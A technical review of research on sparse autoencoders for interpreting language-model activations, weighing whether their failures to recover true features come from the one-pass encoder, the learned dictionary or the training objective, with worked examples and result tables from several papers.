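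The rank argument gives a rough idea of the size of the interference. If A has ones on its diagonal and a rank of at most M, the mean square of its other entries is at least (N − M)/(M(N − 1)). For 16 features in 8 dimensions, the root mean square interference is at least 0.26. For 16,896 features in 768 dimensions, which is closer to a real SAE, it is at least 0.035.

The interference between any one pair of features is small, but it adds up. With 36 equally strong active features and interference of random sign, each active entry is typically off by about a fifth of its value. An encoder can do better if some features rarely occur together, because interference between those features matters little. A bias or threshold can also remove much of the interference from inactive entries. The encoder is therefore likely to make moderate errors in the strengths of active features, and to misidentify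 which features are active mainly when those features are weak.

Vafaii and colleagues prove a related result that doesn't require more features than dimensions. In their model each feature is on or off, and x is the sum of the directions of the features that are on, plus Gaussian noise. If a feature's direction is neither orthogonal nor parallel to that of at least one other feature, no choice of weights, bias and scalar function returns the exact probability that the feature is on.

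When the directions of two features, d₁ and d₂, overlap, the encoder may need to correct d₁·x before using it as evidence for the first feature. If x makes it clear that the second feature is off, no correction is needed. If the second feature is clearly on, the encoder should subtract the overlap d₁·d₂, and if its state is uncertain, the encoder should subtract part of the overlap. The right correction depends on d₂·x as well as d₁·x, but a single weighted sum cannot supply both. This kind of correction is called explaining away. In ablations on synthetic data, Vafaii and colleagues found that the interactions that make these corrections mattered more as superposition increased.

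### Experiments with known features

To measure the effect, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time. They compared an ordinary SAE with a deeper encoder (one with a hidden layer), with sparse coding, and with inference-time optimisation of the SAE's codes. They gave the methods different amounts of help in three settings and scored the codes by MCC:

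| What the method is given | Result for the recovered codes |
|---|---|
| The true codes, as training targets | A deeper encoder with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder |
| The true dictionary | Inference-time optimisation scored highest; deeper encoders scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder |
| Neither | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the rest; the SAE, inference-time optimisation and deeper encoders were about equal |

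The top row is the clearest evidence against the SAE encoder. Both encoders had the same targets, and neither had to learn a dictionary, so the difference must come from the encoders or from how well they trained. Deeper encoders overtook the SAE at about the same total computation, whatever their width. Their advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features.

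The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because a ReLU cannot return negative numbers and the paper describes the strengths as draws from a standard normal distribution, half of which are negative. The comparison between encoders that end in the same nonlinearity is more informative.

The other two rows show how much inference depends on the dictionary. Solving for each code gave the best result with the true dictionary but only matched the SAE's encoder when it used the dictionary the SAE had learned. Sparse coding did better because it used per-input inference throughout training and learned a different dictionary. The dictionaries from sparse coding and the deeper encoder both scored about 10% higher than the SAE's. A weak encoder may therefore reduce performance mainly through its effect on training, as in the VAE experiments of Krishnan and colleagues, where refinement at test time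 alone recovered only part of the loss.

The result with the learned dictionary could underestimate how well inference-time optimisation works, since O'Neill and colleagues used plain gradient steps rather than one of the stronger algorithms described below. The training set was also small, at 1,024 datapoints. But sparse coding beat the SAE for almost every combination of features and dimensions they tried, with 3 or 9 features active. Its advantage was clearest where theory predicts that the codes are recoverable. When they made some features much more common than others, all methods did worse in this setting, and sparse coding still led, but by less.

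Per-input inference is slow. By the paper's operation counts, one optimisation step at this size takes about 1.3 times as much computation as encoding and decoding the input once with the SAE. For large dictionaries the two take about the same amount of computation, so 100 steps take roughly 100 times as long as one pass through the SAE.

### A deeper encoder on GPT-2

O'Neill and colleagues then trained three models on activations from layer 9 of the language model GPT-2 Small. The activations have 768 dimensions, and each model learned 16,896 directions from 406 million tokens of web text. One was an ordinary ReLU SAE, one had an encoder with a hidden layer of 8,448 units, and one used sparse coding with 100 inference steps per batch.

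They scored interpretability for 500 random features per model. GPT-4o received the ten tokens on which a feature was most active, along with the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and wrote a short explanation of the feature. A second copy of GPT-4o used this explanation to predict which of at least ten new examples would activate the feature. The F1 score for these predictions combines the share of positive predictions that were right with the share of activating examples that were found. A perfect score is 1.

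| Model | Normalised squared error | Average active features | Unused directions | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Deeper encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The deeper encoder used fewer active features than the SAE and reconstructed activations more accurately, and its features were much easier to explain. It also had about 11 times as many encoder weights and left twice as many directions unused. The two dictionaries also differ, so the deeper encoder's higher F1 may come from better directions, better codes or both.

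The sparse coding run is weak evidence about exact inference. Its error was higher than the SAE's, partly because it used about half as many features per activation. None of its code entries were exactly zero after 100 steps, and the count of 18.6 includes only entries above 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they had not optimised the method for this scale, and they suspect that poor training explains its low F1. The run doesn't show that exact inference gives less interpretable features than a deeper encoder.

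Another, more theoretical objection to stronger encoders is that a network probably can't run an iterative solver to read its own activations, so features that only such a solver can find may play no role in its computation. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (2024) gives this as a reason why the AI company Anthropic chose SAEs over stronger dictionary learning methods, and calls it an important concern.

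O'Neill and colleagues reply that a language model's activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation, so restricting the encoder to one linear map is too strict. This is a fair point about how the network writes features, but the objection is about how later layers read them. The F1 scores don't answer the objection either, because they test whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, and it can do so even if the network never uses the feature. Changing the feature's strength and observing the network's output would be a more direct test of whether the network uses it.

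### Inference-time optimisation with gradient pursuit

The concern is weaker if an ordinary SAE learns the dictionary and a solver replaces the encoder only afterwards. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this setup with gradient pursuit, an existing algorithm.

Gradient pursuit builds on matching pursuit, which constructs a code one feature at a time. Matching pursuit finds the direction with the largest inner product with the unexplained part of x, sets its strength to that inner product, subtracts its contribution and repeats. It does not go back to correct the earlier strengths, which are usually wrong when directions overlap. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects them by least squares after each step, but the matrix operations this requires run poorly on GPUs. Gradient pursuit replaces the exact solution with one gradient step on the chosen strengths:

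    1. Compute the unexplained part:              r = x − D s
    2. Find the direction with the largest inner product with r and add it to the chosen set
    3. Form the gradient g:                       the inner products with r for chosen directions,

zero for all others
    4. Compute the best step size:                α = (c·r)/(c·c),  where c = D g
    5. Update and remove negative strengths:      s ← max(0, s + α g)

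The step size in line 4 is the value of α that minimises ||r − αc||². The inner products in line 3 are already available from line 2, so the correction needs little extra computation. Running n steps gives a code with at most n active features.

For example, take the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose inner product is 0.6, and let the true code be (1, 0.5). Then x = (1.3, 0.4).

| Method | Code | Squared error |
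|---|---|---|
| One pass, with the dictionary's directions as encoder weights | (1.3, 1.1) | 0.666 |
| Gradient pursuit, two steps | (1.3, 0.32) | 0.058 |
| Gradient pursuit, three steps | (1.11, 0.32) | 0.021 |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit, two steps | (1, 0.5) | 0 |

The one-pass encoder counts the overlap twice. Gradient pursuit first assigns all of it to d₁, which leaves too little for d₂, and begins to correct this in the third step.

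Google DeepMind applied gradient pursuit to dictionaries from SAEs trained with different L1 penalties on a one-layer language model. The team measured loss recovered, which is how much of the model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. At equal numbers of active features, gradient pursuit generally recovered clearly more than the trained encoders, and results were similar on larger models. It also did better than a method that kept the encoder's choice of features and optimised only their strengths, so correcting shrinkage does not explain the whole gain. It performed very poorly with a random dictionary of the same size, so a strong solver cannot make up for bad dictionary directions.

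The comparison somewhat disadvantages the encoder, because SAE encoders often produce many tiny activations that barely affect the reconstruction but count as active features. Gradient pursuit rarely does this, since it tends to give each feature it picks a substantial activation.

The dictionary from an SAE with an average of 99 active features gave the best results at every level of sparsity. It beat a dictionary trained for 20 features even when only 20 were allowed per activation. Keeping only the encoder's largest activations led to a similar conclusion. The best encoder and sparsity for learning a dictionary may therefore differ from the best ones for using it.

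The two methods often disagree about which features are active. For one arbitrarily chosen feature, Google DeepMind plotted the activation strengths from gradient pursuit against those from the encoder. The two agreed closely when the feature was strongly active, but weak activations were barely correlated. This could mean weak activations are mostly noise, or that one of the methods is better at detecting weak but real features. The team manually inspected a few features and saw no obvious difference in interpretability, but did not recommend replacing encoders without a more detailed study.

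### Training with matching pursuit as the encoder

Inference-time optimisation does not change the dictionary, which was trained with the weak encoder. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses matching pursuit as the encoder during training. Its MP-SAE has no separate encoder weights and runs a fixed number of matching pursuit steps with the decoder's dictionary. Training adjusts the dictionary through those steps. Each step compares the unexplained part of the input with every dictionary direction, so a code with ten features takes about ten times as much computation as one encoder pass.

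They argue that ordinary SAEs tend to learn dictionaries with nearly orthogonal directions because one-pass inference only works reliably with those. Suppose two directions have an inner product of 0.9 and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. If the encoder weights are the dictionary directions, the two features score 1 and 0.9, and a TopK encoder with k = 2 selects both. Matching pursuit selects the first feature and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a residual of zero, so it doesn't select the second. An SAE trained with matching pursuit can therefore keep similar directions in its dictionary and choose between them for each input.

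Costa and colleagues found this pattern on MNIST images. They measured redundancy by how strongly a direction can overlap with a group of others. The MP-SAE's dictionary was more redundant than those of four ordinary SAEs with different nonlinearities, but the directions the MP-SAE selected for a single image were less redundant. It also reconstructed images better at every sparsity level they tested. With ten active features, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the ordinary SAEs levelled off. The MP-SAE's early steps tended to pick directions that resembled whole digits, and its later steps added pen strokes.

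Better reconstruction does not show that the directions are right, as the previous section explained. The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), therefore includes a test with known features. The test uses 20 concepts in a two-level tree, with 11 parents, three of which have three children each. Directions on different levels are orthogonal, while those on the same level can be similar.

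ReLU SAEs and BatchTopK SAEs, which apply the TopK limit to a whole batch at once, pulled the children's directions towards their parents'. A Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size, kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative inner products that the true directions did not have. Only the MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure, as long as directions on the same level were not too similar. Since all the models learned their dictionaries from the same kind of data, this result supports the view that a better inference procedure can lead to a better dictionary. But the test suits matching pursuit, because the part still unexplained after each step is orthogonal to the direction just subtracted.

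On activations from four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, the MP-SAE explained more of the variance at comparable sparsity. Its error never increases with further steps, so users can choose the number of active features after training. A TopK SAE's error can rise if they allow more active features than it was trained with.

The method also seems to change which features an SAE finds. CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, yet most features of ordinary SAEs respond to only one of the two. The MP-SAE had many more features that respond to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that once the early steps have removed what is specific to images or to text, later steps can pick up what the two share. It presents the MP-SAE as a tool for studying hierarchical features, not as a generally better SAE. Matching pursuit is greedy, so an early mistake can affect every later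 choice, and the method may be a poor fit for features without a hierarchy.

### Blaming the encoder for unused and absorbed features

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) also trace a familiar defect of SAEs, dead features that never activate, to the encoder. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, they argue that when directions overlap, the best code changes too abruptly with x for a shallow encoder to learn. For instance, if two active directions have an inner product of 0.9, a small change in x can change their strengths 3.2 times as much as it would if the directions were orthogonal.

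They tested this on synthetic data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, with 16 of them active at a time. When the feature directions were independent, all the methods worked reasonably well. When the typical inner product between directions was about 0.9, over 95% of a TopK SAE's features died at typical sparsity levels. Chaudhry and colleagues propose keeping the shallow encoder but changing the penalty. They add a small squared penalty, which makes the best code more stable, and weaken the L1 penalty for features that are often active. This reduced the share of dead features to about 41%.

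Changing the objective was enough to help, so the experiment supports a mismatch between encoder and objective more than a fault of the encoder alone. The TopK figure also overstates the problem in practice, because developers usually train TopK SAEs with an extra loss that revives dead features, and Chaudhry and colleagues trained all their models without any such aid. TopK also has no L1 penalty, so its failure is only indirect evidence for an argument about the L1 solution.

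Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) make the broadest claim in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*. They blame the shared encoder for dead features, features that are almost always active, the splitting of one concept across several features, and feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on inputs that a more specific one covers. They report that refining the encoder's code for each input, or replacing the encoder with a per-input solver, significantly reduced these defects.

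Papernotes' *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, a machine-written summary of the paper, gives figures for two language models, Pythia and Gemma. They are second-hand and so less certain than the others in this section. Lower is better in every column:

| Model and SAE | Inference | Normalised squared error | Dead features | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, TopK | Encoder only | 1.499 | 31% | 0.225 |
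| Pythia, TopK | Encoder, then refinement | 0.087 | 2% | 0.134 |
| Pythia, LocA-SAE | Grouped encoders | 0.427 | 0% | 0.055 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder only | 0.341 | 10% | 0.923 |
| Gemma, JumpReLU | Encoder, then refinement | 0.236 | 9% | 0.000 |

The Pythia baseline looks broken. Its normalised error is above 1, which usually means that the reconstruction is worse than a constant guess, so almost any change to the codes would have improved it. The Gemma baseline is more reasonable, and refinement eliminated absorption there while barely changing the share of dead features.

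Sun and colleagues propose LocA-SAE as a compromise between one shared encoder and a separate optimisation for each input. According to Papernotes, it starts from a trained SAE and measures how much the inputs that activate each feature vary in direction. It then sorts the features into eight groups by this measure and gives each group its own encoder and limit on active features, while all groups share one decoder.

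The separate encoders themselves probably do not explain the improvement. Every feature in an ordinary SAE already has its own encoder weights, so if each group's encoder is a linear map, the eight together are equivalent to one ordinary linear encoder. The main structural change would then be each group's separate limit on active features, and the theorem of O'Neill and colleagues would still apply. The additional training after the grouping may also have helped.

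Varying the number of refinement steps is a better test of whether the amortization gap causes these defects. For a BatchTopK SAE, Papernotes reports that going from 5 to 50 steps cut the normalised error from 0.477 to 0.046, while the absorption rate rose from 0.110 to 0.121. If the gap were the main cause of absorption, this improvement in the codes should have reduced absorption further. Vafaii and colleagues count the paper among those with mixed results for iterative inference on language models. On synthetic data, Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that replacing the encoder while keeping the learned dictionary did not close the gap in recovering the true features.

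## The view that the learned dictionary limits sparse autoencoders

Barin-Pacela and colleagues argue that SAEs fail to recover features mainly because their dictionaries point in the wrong directions, which no per-input solver can correct. The evidence is strong for some of the SAEs they trained but weaker for TopK SAEs and for large dictionaries. It also does not settle whether a weak encoder caused the wrong directions.

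### New combinations of known features

Barin-Pacela and colleagues generated each activation from a known random dictionary, with k features active at strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The task was to tell whether the first feature's strength exceeded 0.5. The first feature occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data. Training inputs without the first feature could contain any of the others, so the test data had new combinations of features but no new features.

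The three directions 120 degrees apart from the earlier example show why this is a demanding test. Suppose the first and third features never occur together in training. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained directly on activations, can then use a shortcut. Because the directions sum to zero, it can write every input in terms of d₁ and d₂ and use the coefficient of d₁ as its estimate of the first feature:

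    first and second active:   z₁d₁ + z₂d₂                          estimate: z₁
    second and third active:   z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ = −z₃d₁ + (z₂ − z₃)d₂    estimate: −z₃
    first and third active:    z₁d₁ + z₃d₃ = (z₁ − z₃)d₁ − z₃d₂     estimate: z₁ − z₃

The estimate is on the correct side of 0.5 for every training input. For the new pair, a strong third feature hides the first, and accuracy falls to 62.5% if both strengths are uniform. A solver that has all three directions and allows no negative entries handles the new pair as well as the old ones, because it never learned which features occur together.

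An SAE's encoder can learn a similar shortcut. Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to an SAE's encoder in their own three-feature example. The encoder recovered the features almost perfectly for pairs seen in training, but assigned every input with the new pair to one of those pairs. The near-perfect codes in training suggest that the dictionary was about right and that this failure came from the encoder. VAE encoders overfit to their training images in a similar way, but here the test inputs also come from a different distribution.

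### Replacing the encoder

The main experiments used the solver FISTA. It repeats ISTA's gradient step and threshold but adds momentum from the previous update, so it reaches the same optimum in fewer steps.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared five ways of obtaining codes for data with 10 active features. The second row of the table is classical dictionary learning, which alternates between solving for the codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary to fit them. The range in that row is for the smaller problems.

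| Dictionary | How the codes are found | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Classical dictionary learning | FISTA | about 0.75–0.95 |
| From a trained SAE | The SAE's encoder | about 0.15–0.4 |
| From a trained SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | about 0.15–0.4 |
| From a trained SAE | FISTA, starting from the encoder's code | about 0.15–0.4 |

With the true dictionary, recovery was near perfect, so the problem was solvable. With the SAE's dictionary, FISTA did about as well as the encoder. The last two rows had to agree because the objective is convex and 100 iterations were enough to converge from either starting point.

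They also compared the dictionaries by measuring the cosine between each learned direction and the true one it matched. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning reached a cosine above 0.9, while most SAEs levelled off below that. Changing the lengths of the SAEs' directions made no difference, so the error was in where they pointed.

More training data helped the classical method but hardly helped the SAEs. With 100 features, the classical method's MCC rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of training inputs increased from 100 to 1,000. The MCC of ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 inputs, and that of JumpReLU SAEs fell from 0.45 to below 0.1.

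The classical method's advantage disappeared as the number of features grew. With up to 500 features, a classifier trained on its codes reached an accuracy of 0.92 on new combinations, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. With 10,000 features, the classical method's MCC was only about 0.3, while FISTA with the true dictionary still gave an accuracy of about 0.97. At that size, the classical method did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, whereas the SAEs did worse on the new ones.

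### TopK, weak penalties and scarce data

TopK SAEs don't fit this pattern well. With 100 features, their learned directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and the TopK dictionary with a replacement encoder reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. At this size, the MCC of the TopK encoder's codes levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45 on familiar combinations, and only about half of the features it activated were truly active. If these figures are comparable, replacing the encoder roughly doubled recovery, as the encoder view predicts.

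The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs may have learned bad dictionaries because their training barely enforced sparsity. Their sparsity penalty had a weight of 0.0001, a thousandth of the weight that FISTA used. On the smaller problems, they activated about 90% of all features. With 10 of 100 features truly active, only about a tenth of the features they activated were correct, which is no better than activating every feature. When an SAE can use nearly every direction for every input, training does little to align any direction with a single feature.

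Barin-Pacela and colleagues checked whether the mismatch in penalties had distorted the encoder swap. They varied FISTA's penalty weight from 0.001 to 2 and found that about 0.5 worked best for most SAE dictionaries. With 5,000 features, this weight raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary. Better inference therefore closed roughly a fifth of the gap, and the dictionary accounted for the rest. However, they changed the penalty only in the solver and did not retrain the SAEs with a stronger one.

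A lack of data may be a simpler explanation for the failure at large sizes. The comparison used 5,000 training inputs at every size. With 5,000 features and 10 active at a time, each feature appeared only about ten times. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that the number of inputs needed to identify a dictionary grows at least with the square of its size. About 1,000 inputs were enough for 100 features, so quadratic scaling would require 2.5 million for 5,000.

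The cosines at this size, about 0.2 to 0.35 for both SAEs and the classical method, fit that explanation. The number of dimensions followed a formula from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse codes from few measurements. For n features it is roughly 2k ln(n/k), which gives 47 dimensions for 100 features and about 125 for 5,000. In 125 dimensions, the closest of 5,000 random directions to any given one has a cosine of about 0.3, so the learned dictionaries were hardly better than random. Of the roughly 120 features that the ReLU SAE activated per input, about one was correct. But matching learned features to true ones means little when the directions are this bad, so this figure is almost no evidence about the encoder.

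Even where the dictionary is clearly at fault, replacing the encoder of a finished SAE doesn't show why the dictionary is bad. Training adjusts the directions to fit the encoder's codes, much as a VAE's decoder adapts to its encoder. The classical method adjusted its directions to fit FISTA's codes and learned better directions from the same amount of data. O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern, as per-input optimisation only matched the encoder when it used the SAE's own dictionary. The two groups' results therefore agree more than their conclusions do. The dictionary can be the bottleneck in a finished SAE even if the encoder is partly responsible for how the dictionary turned out.

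However, TopK SAEs also have a one-pass encoder, and with 100 features they learned good directions. A weak encoder therefore does not always prevent a good dictionary, at least on small problems. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used the TopK dictionary as the starting point for classical dictionary learning with 100 features. Five rounds raised the MCC from 0.87 to 0.94, a level that took about 50 rounds to reach from a random start.

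### Conflicting statements of the result

Published abstracts of this work give opposite conclusions. In the abstract on the proceedings page of the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute the failures of SAEs on new combinations to amortization. They write that the amortization gap "dominates all other error sources" and that per-input inference substantially improves performance even with a dictionary learned by an SAE. In the abstract listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they instead describe the failure as a dictionary learning challenge, "not an amortisation problem". They also attribute it to the dictionary in the preprint's abstract and conclusion.

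The preprint contains support for both positions. Its main text reports that replacing the encoder gives no consistent gain in accuracy on new combinations. An appendix on larger problems reports that FISTA on the SAE's dictionary consistently improves on the encoder, with the largest gains on new combinations. Elsewhere the text still calls the encoder the bottleneck.

Some of the paper's numbers also differ between sections. The MCC for FISTA with the true dictionary is at least 0.95 in the results section but at least 0.83 in the conclusion. Classical dictionary learning beats the linear probe up to 500 features in the results section and up to 1,000 in the conclusion. The main text reports that the TopK SAE's advantage in finding the right directions vanishes at large sizes, but a caption in the appendix puts its cosine above 0.9 at every size. Only the third difference matters much to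 the argument, because a TopK dictionary that stayed accurate with thousands of features would contradict the claim that dictionaries are the general problem.

### Sparse probing on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used sparse probing on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, training a simple classifier to predict a property of a text from its codes. Averaged over eight datasets, accuracy was 95.79% with codes from classical dictionary learning with FISTA, 94.63% with codes from a TopK SAE, and 95.62% with a linear probe on the activations themselves. Classical dictionary learning beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets.

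On Pythia-70M, sparse coding reached 92.38% and the linear probe 92.21%, a difference within the margin of error. The training data for this model was only 50,000 tokens, compared with the 406 million that O'Neill and colleagues used for GPT-2.

These results show that classical dictionary learning is feasible on activations from real models. They are weak evidence about what limits SAEs, because the comparison with the TopK SAE changes both the dictionary and the inference method. The datasets also don't withhold combinations of features, so they don't test the failure studied in the synthetic experiments.

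High probing accuracy does not require recovering the features either. In the synthetic experiments with 10,000 features, the linear probe's estimates of all the features had an MCC of only 0.07, but its estimate of the first feature still separated the two classes well. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Other ways to build a dictionary

If SAE training were bad at finding dictionaries, a different algorithm should be able to find better ones. Valentin and colleagues tested this on real activations with a scaled-up version of K-SVD, an older method that has no encoder network and doesn't train by gradient descent:

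    1. Find a sparse code for every input with matching pursuit
    2. For each direction d_j:
         take the inputs whose codes use d_j
         subtract the contributions of all other directions
         replace d_j with the single direction that best explains what is left
    3. Repeat

The original algorithm could handle tens of thousands of inputs with hundreds of dimensions. Valentin and colleagues' version updates many directions in parallel and handles millions of inputs with thousands of dimensions. Its dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M did about as well as SAEs on six metrics from SAEBench, and the results were similar for the vision model DINOv2. They conclude that SAEs find strong solutions to the dictionary learning problem.

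This result is the best evidence from real models against the dictionary view, but it doesn't refute that view. Two methods can get equal scores because both find good dictionaries or because both fail in ways the benchmark can't detect. In the synthetic experiments with 5,000 features, SAEs and classical dictionary learning also did about equally well, and neither found the true features. The result on real models does count against the narrower claim that SAEs are worse than classical methods at learning dictionaries.

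Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, simplify dictionary learning much further. An ITDA's dictionary consists of activations that the language model produced for particular tokens. The method goes through the training data, reconstructs each activation by matching pursuit with the current dictionary, and adds the activation to the dictionary if the error exceeds a threshold. It requires no encoder training, and each direction is labelled with the prompt and token that produced it.

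Building an ITDA takes about 1% of the time and data needed to train an SAE. For GPT-2 Small, building an ITDA took 8 minutes on average, compared with 2 to 8 hours for training an SAE. Leask and colleagues could therefore build ITDAs for Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters on a single consumer GPU.

ITDAs generally recovered more of the loss than ReLU SAEs and less than TopK SAEs on Pythia models, and they recovered much less than SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. An ITDA uses a stronger inference method than an SAE, so its deficit on Gemma probably comes from its dictionary. This supports the view that good dictionary directions matter more than a good solver, although the SAEs were also trained on hundreds of times more data.

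Superposition is a reason to expect poor directions. Under superposition, an activation is already a sum of several features, so a dictionary of activations contains mixtures. The labels can mislead for the same reason. One direction from the 70-billion-parameter model came from the token "a" but responded most strongly to text about helping students with homework.

### Sparsity during training

The number of active features during training also affects the dictionary. In Google DeepMind's experiments with gradient pursuit, the SAE trained with 99 active features had the best dictionary, even for much sparser codes. The solver was the same throughout, so the difference came from the dictionaries. The team suggested training SAEs with more active features than seems best for interpretability and reducing the number afterwards.

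A small example shows how too strict a limit can favour wrong directions. Let d₁ and d₂ be perpendicular features of strength 1. Only d₁ is active in 40% of inputs, both are active in 40%, and only d₂ is active in 20%. The table compares the true dictionary with one that replaces d₂ with the merged direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2. The entries are average squared errors with the best non-negative codes.

| Dictionary | One active direction allowed | Two active directions allowed |
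|---|---|---|
| d₁ and d₂ | 0.4 | 0 |
| d₁ and the merged direction | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The merged dictionary has lower error than the true dictionary when each input has one active direction, so training would lead to it, but it has higher error when each input has two. Once training has merged the directions, no solver can represent the second feature correctly when it occurs alone.

Google DeepMind compared the dictionaries by loss recovered, so the ones that scored better are not necessarily closer to the true features. Adding active features also can't help indefinitely, because the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs that used about 90% of their directions for each synthetic input had poor dictionaries.

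### Better reconstruction without better recovery

Much of the evidence for the encoder view concerns reconstruction. On a fixed dictionary, a better solver lowers the error or preserves more of the language model's performance. The evidence for the dictionary view concerns recovery, meaning whether the codes or directions match the true features. Both sets of results can be right, because a solver can reduce the error even when the dictionary's directions are wrong.

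Suppose a dictionary contains two perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂, but lacks a third feature m, which has an inner product of 0.3 with d₂ and 0 with d₁. For the input d₁ + m, the correct code for the two known features is (1, 0), which leaves a squared error of 1. Two steps of matching pursuit return (1, 0.3) and lower the error to 0.91 by activating d₂, which isn't in the input. An encoder with a threshold above 0.3 would leave d₂ inactive and have a higher error but a more accurate code.

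In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found this problem on a much larger scale. Their synthetic benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies in which a feature can be active only when its parent is. They trained SAEs with 4,096 directions, because real SAEs probably also have fewer directions than the language model has features. Each SAE saw 200 million inputs, so a shortage of data is a less likely explanation than in the experiments with 5,000 inputs.

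SAEs that use matching pursuit as their encoder reconstructed the activations better without learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to overfitting to "superposition noise", the interference from overlapping features, and suggest that it may explain why the simple linear encoder has been so hard to beat. In the test by Costa and colleagues, by contrast, the same kind of SAE best recovered a hierarchy of 20 concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger benchmark resembles a language model more closely, but its result may not extend to other solvers. This version of matching pursuit always takes a fixed number of steps, even when little of the input is left to explain, whereas FISTA's penalty keeps weak features at zero.

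SAEs with ordinary encoders can also reconstruct well but recover few of the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs of exactly the right size and sparsity on data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The setting is difficult, since the formula that fitted Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments would require about 200 dimensions. Even so, a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features in the paper's "constant" setting, so the other SAEs' failure was not inevitable.

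In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations poorly but learned the most accurate feature directions and were the best at detecting when features were active. They use the ordinary one-pass encoder and differ from a standard SAE mainly in the training loss, which also requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct each activation on its own.

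## The view that the training objective limits sparse autoencoders

An SAE's training objective rewards codes that reconstruct an activation accurately from few directions, but it has no term for whether the network uses those directions. An SAE could therefore have no amortization gap and the best possible dictionary for its loss, and still return features the network doesn't use.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If the true code is (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the second and third features mostly cancel and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). A ReLU encoder with these directions as weights returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). This code reconstructs the activation exactly and has the smallest L1 penalty of all non-negative codes that do. A per-input solver would return the same code apart from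 shrinkage. With e for the error in the code,

    e = s_true − ŝ = (0, 0.8, 0.8)
    reconstruction error:   ||D e||² = 0
    error in the code:      ||e||²   = 1.28

The two errors differ by eᵀ(DᵀD − I)e, which is zero for every e only if the directions are orthogonal. When the directions overlap, mistakes in the code can cancel out in the reconstruction. In this example, though, part of the problem is that the activation contains only the difference between the second and third strengths, so later layers could not recover the individual strengths from it either.

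Cui and colleagues analyse SAEs that have no biases or sparsity penalty and use the transposed dictionary as encoder weights. They prove that such an SAE recovers every code if the features are so sparse that almost no activation contains two of them. Real SAEs typically have dozens of active features per activation. For less sparse features, they state that the true directions still minimise the loss if they form opposite pairs or regular polygons, but that the codes come out too small or vanish. With three directions 120 degrees apart, the encoder turns the true code (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 0, 0). Of the codes that reconstruct the activation exactly, (0.4, 0.2, 0) has the smallest L1 penalty, so a solver would get closer to the true code but would also miss the third feature.

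The claim about polygons is too strong. Making all the weights in the 120-degree example 5% larger raises the squared error from 0 to 0.01 when one feature is active at strength 1, but lowers it from 0.25 to 0.20 when two are. The true directions are therefore not optimal if pairs are reasonably common. With four directions, the SAE could reconstruct every activation in the plane perfectly from two perpendicular axes and their negatives, whatever the true features are. This correction supports the paper's broader conclusion that low reconstruction error does not identify the features. The paper's proposed remedy changes only the loss, giving less weight to errors in activation dimensions where more features overlap. Cui and colleagues report that this made SAE features more interpretable.

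### Which features a network can read

Anthropic chose an SAE for *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) out of concern that a stronger method might find features the network does not use. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, when the first two features are active at strength 1, a neuron in the next layer with input weights d₁ receives 0.5. The SAE's encoder also returns 0.5, while a per-input solver returns 0.9. The solver is closer to the true strength, but if the network uses 0.5, the encoder's code describes the network's computation better.

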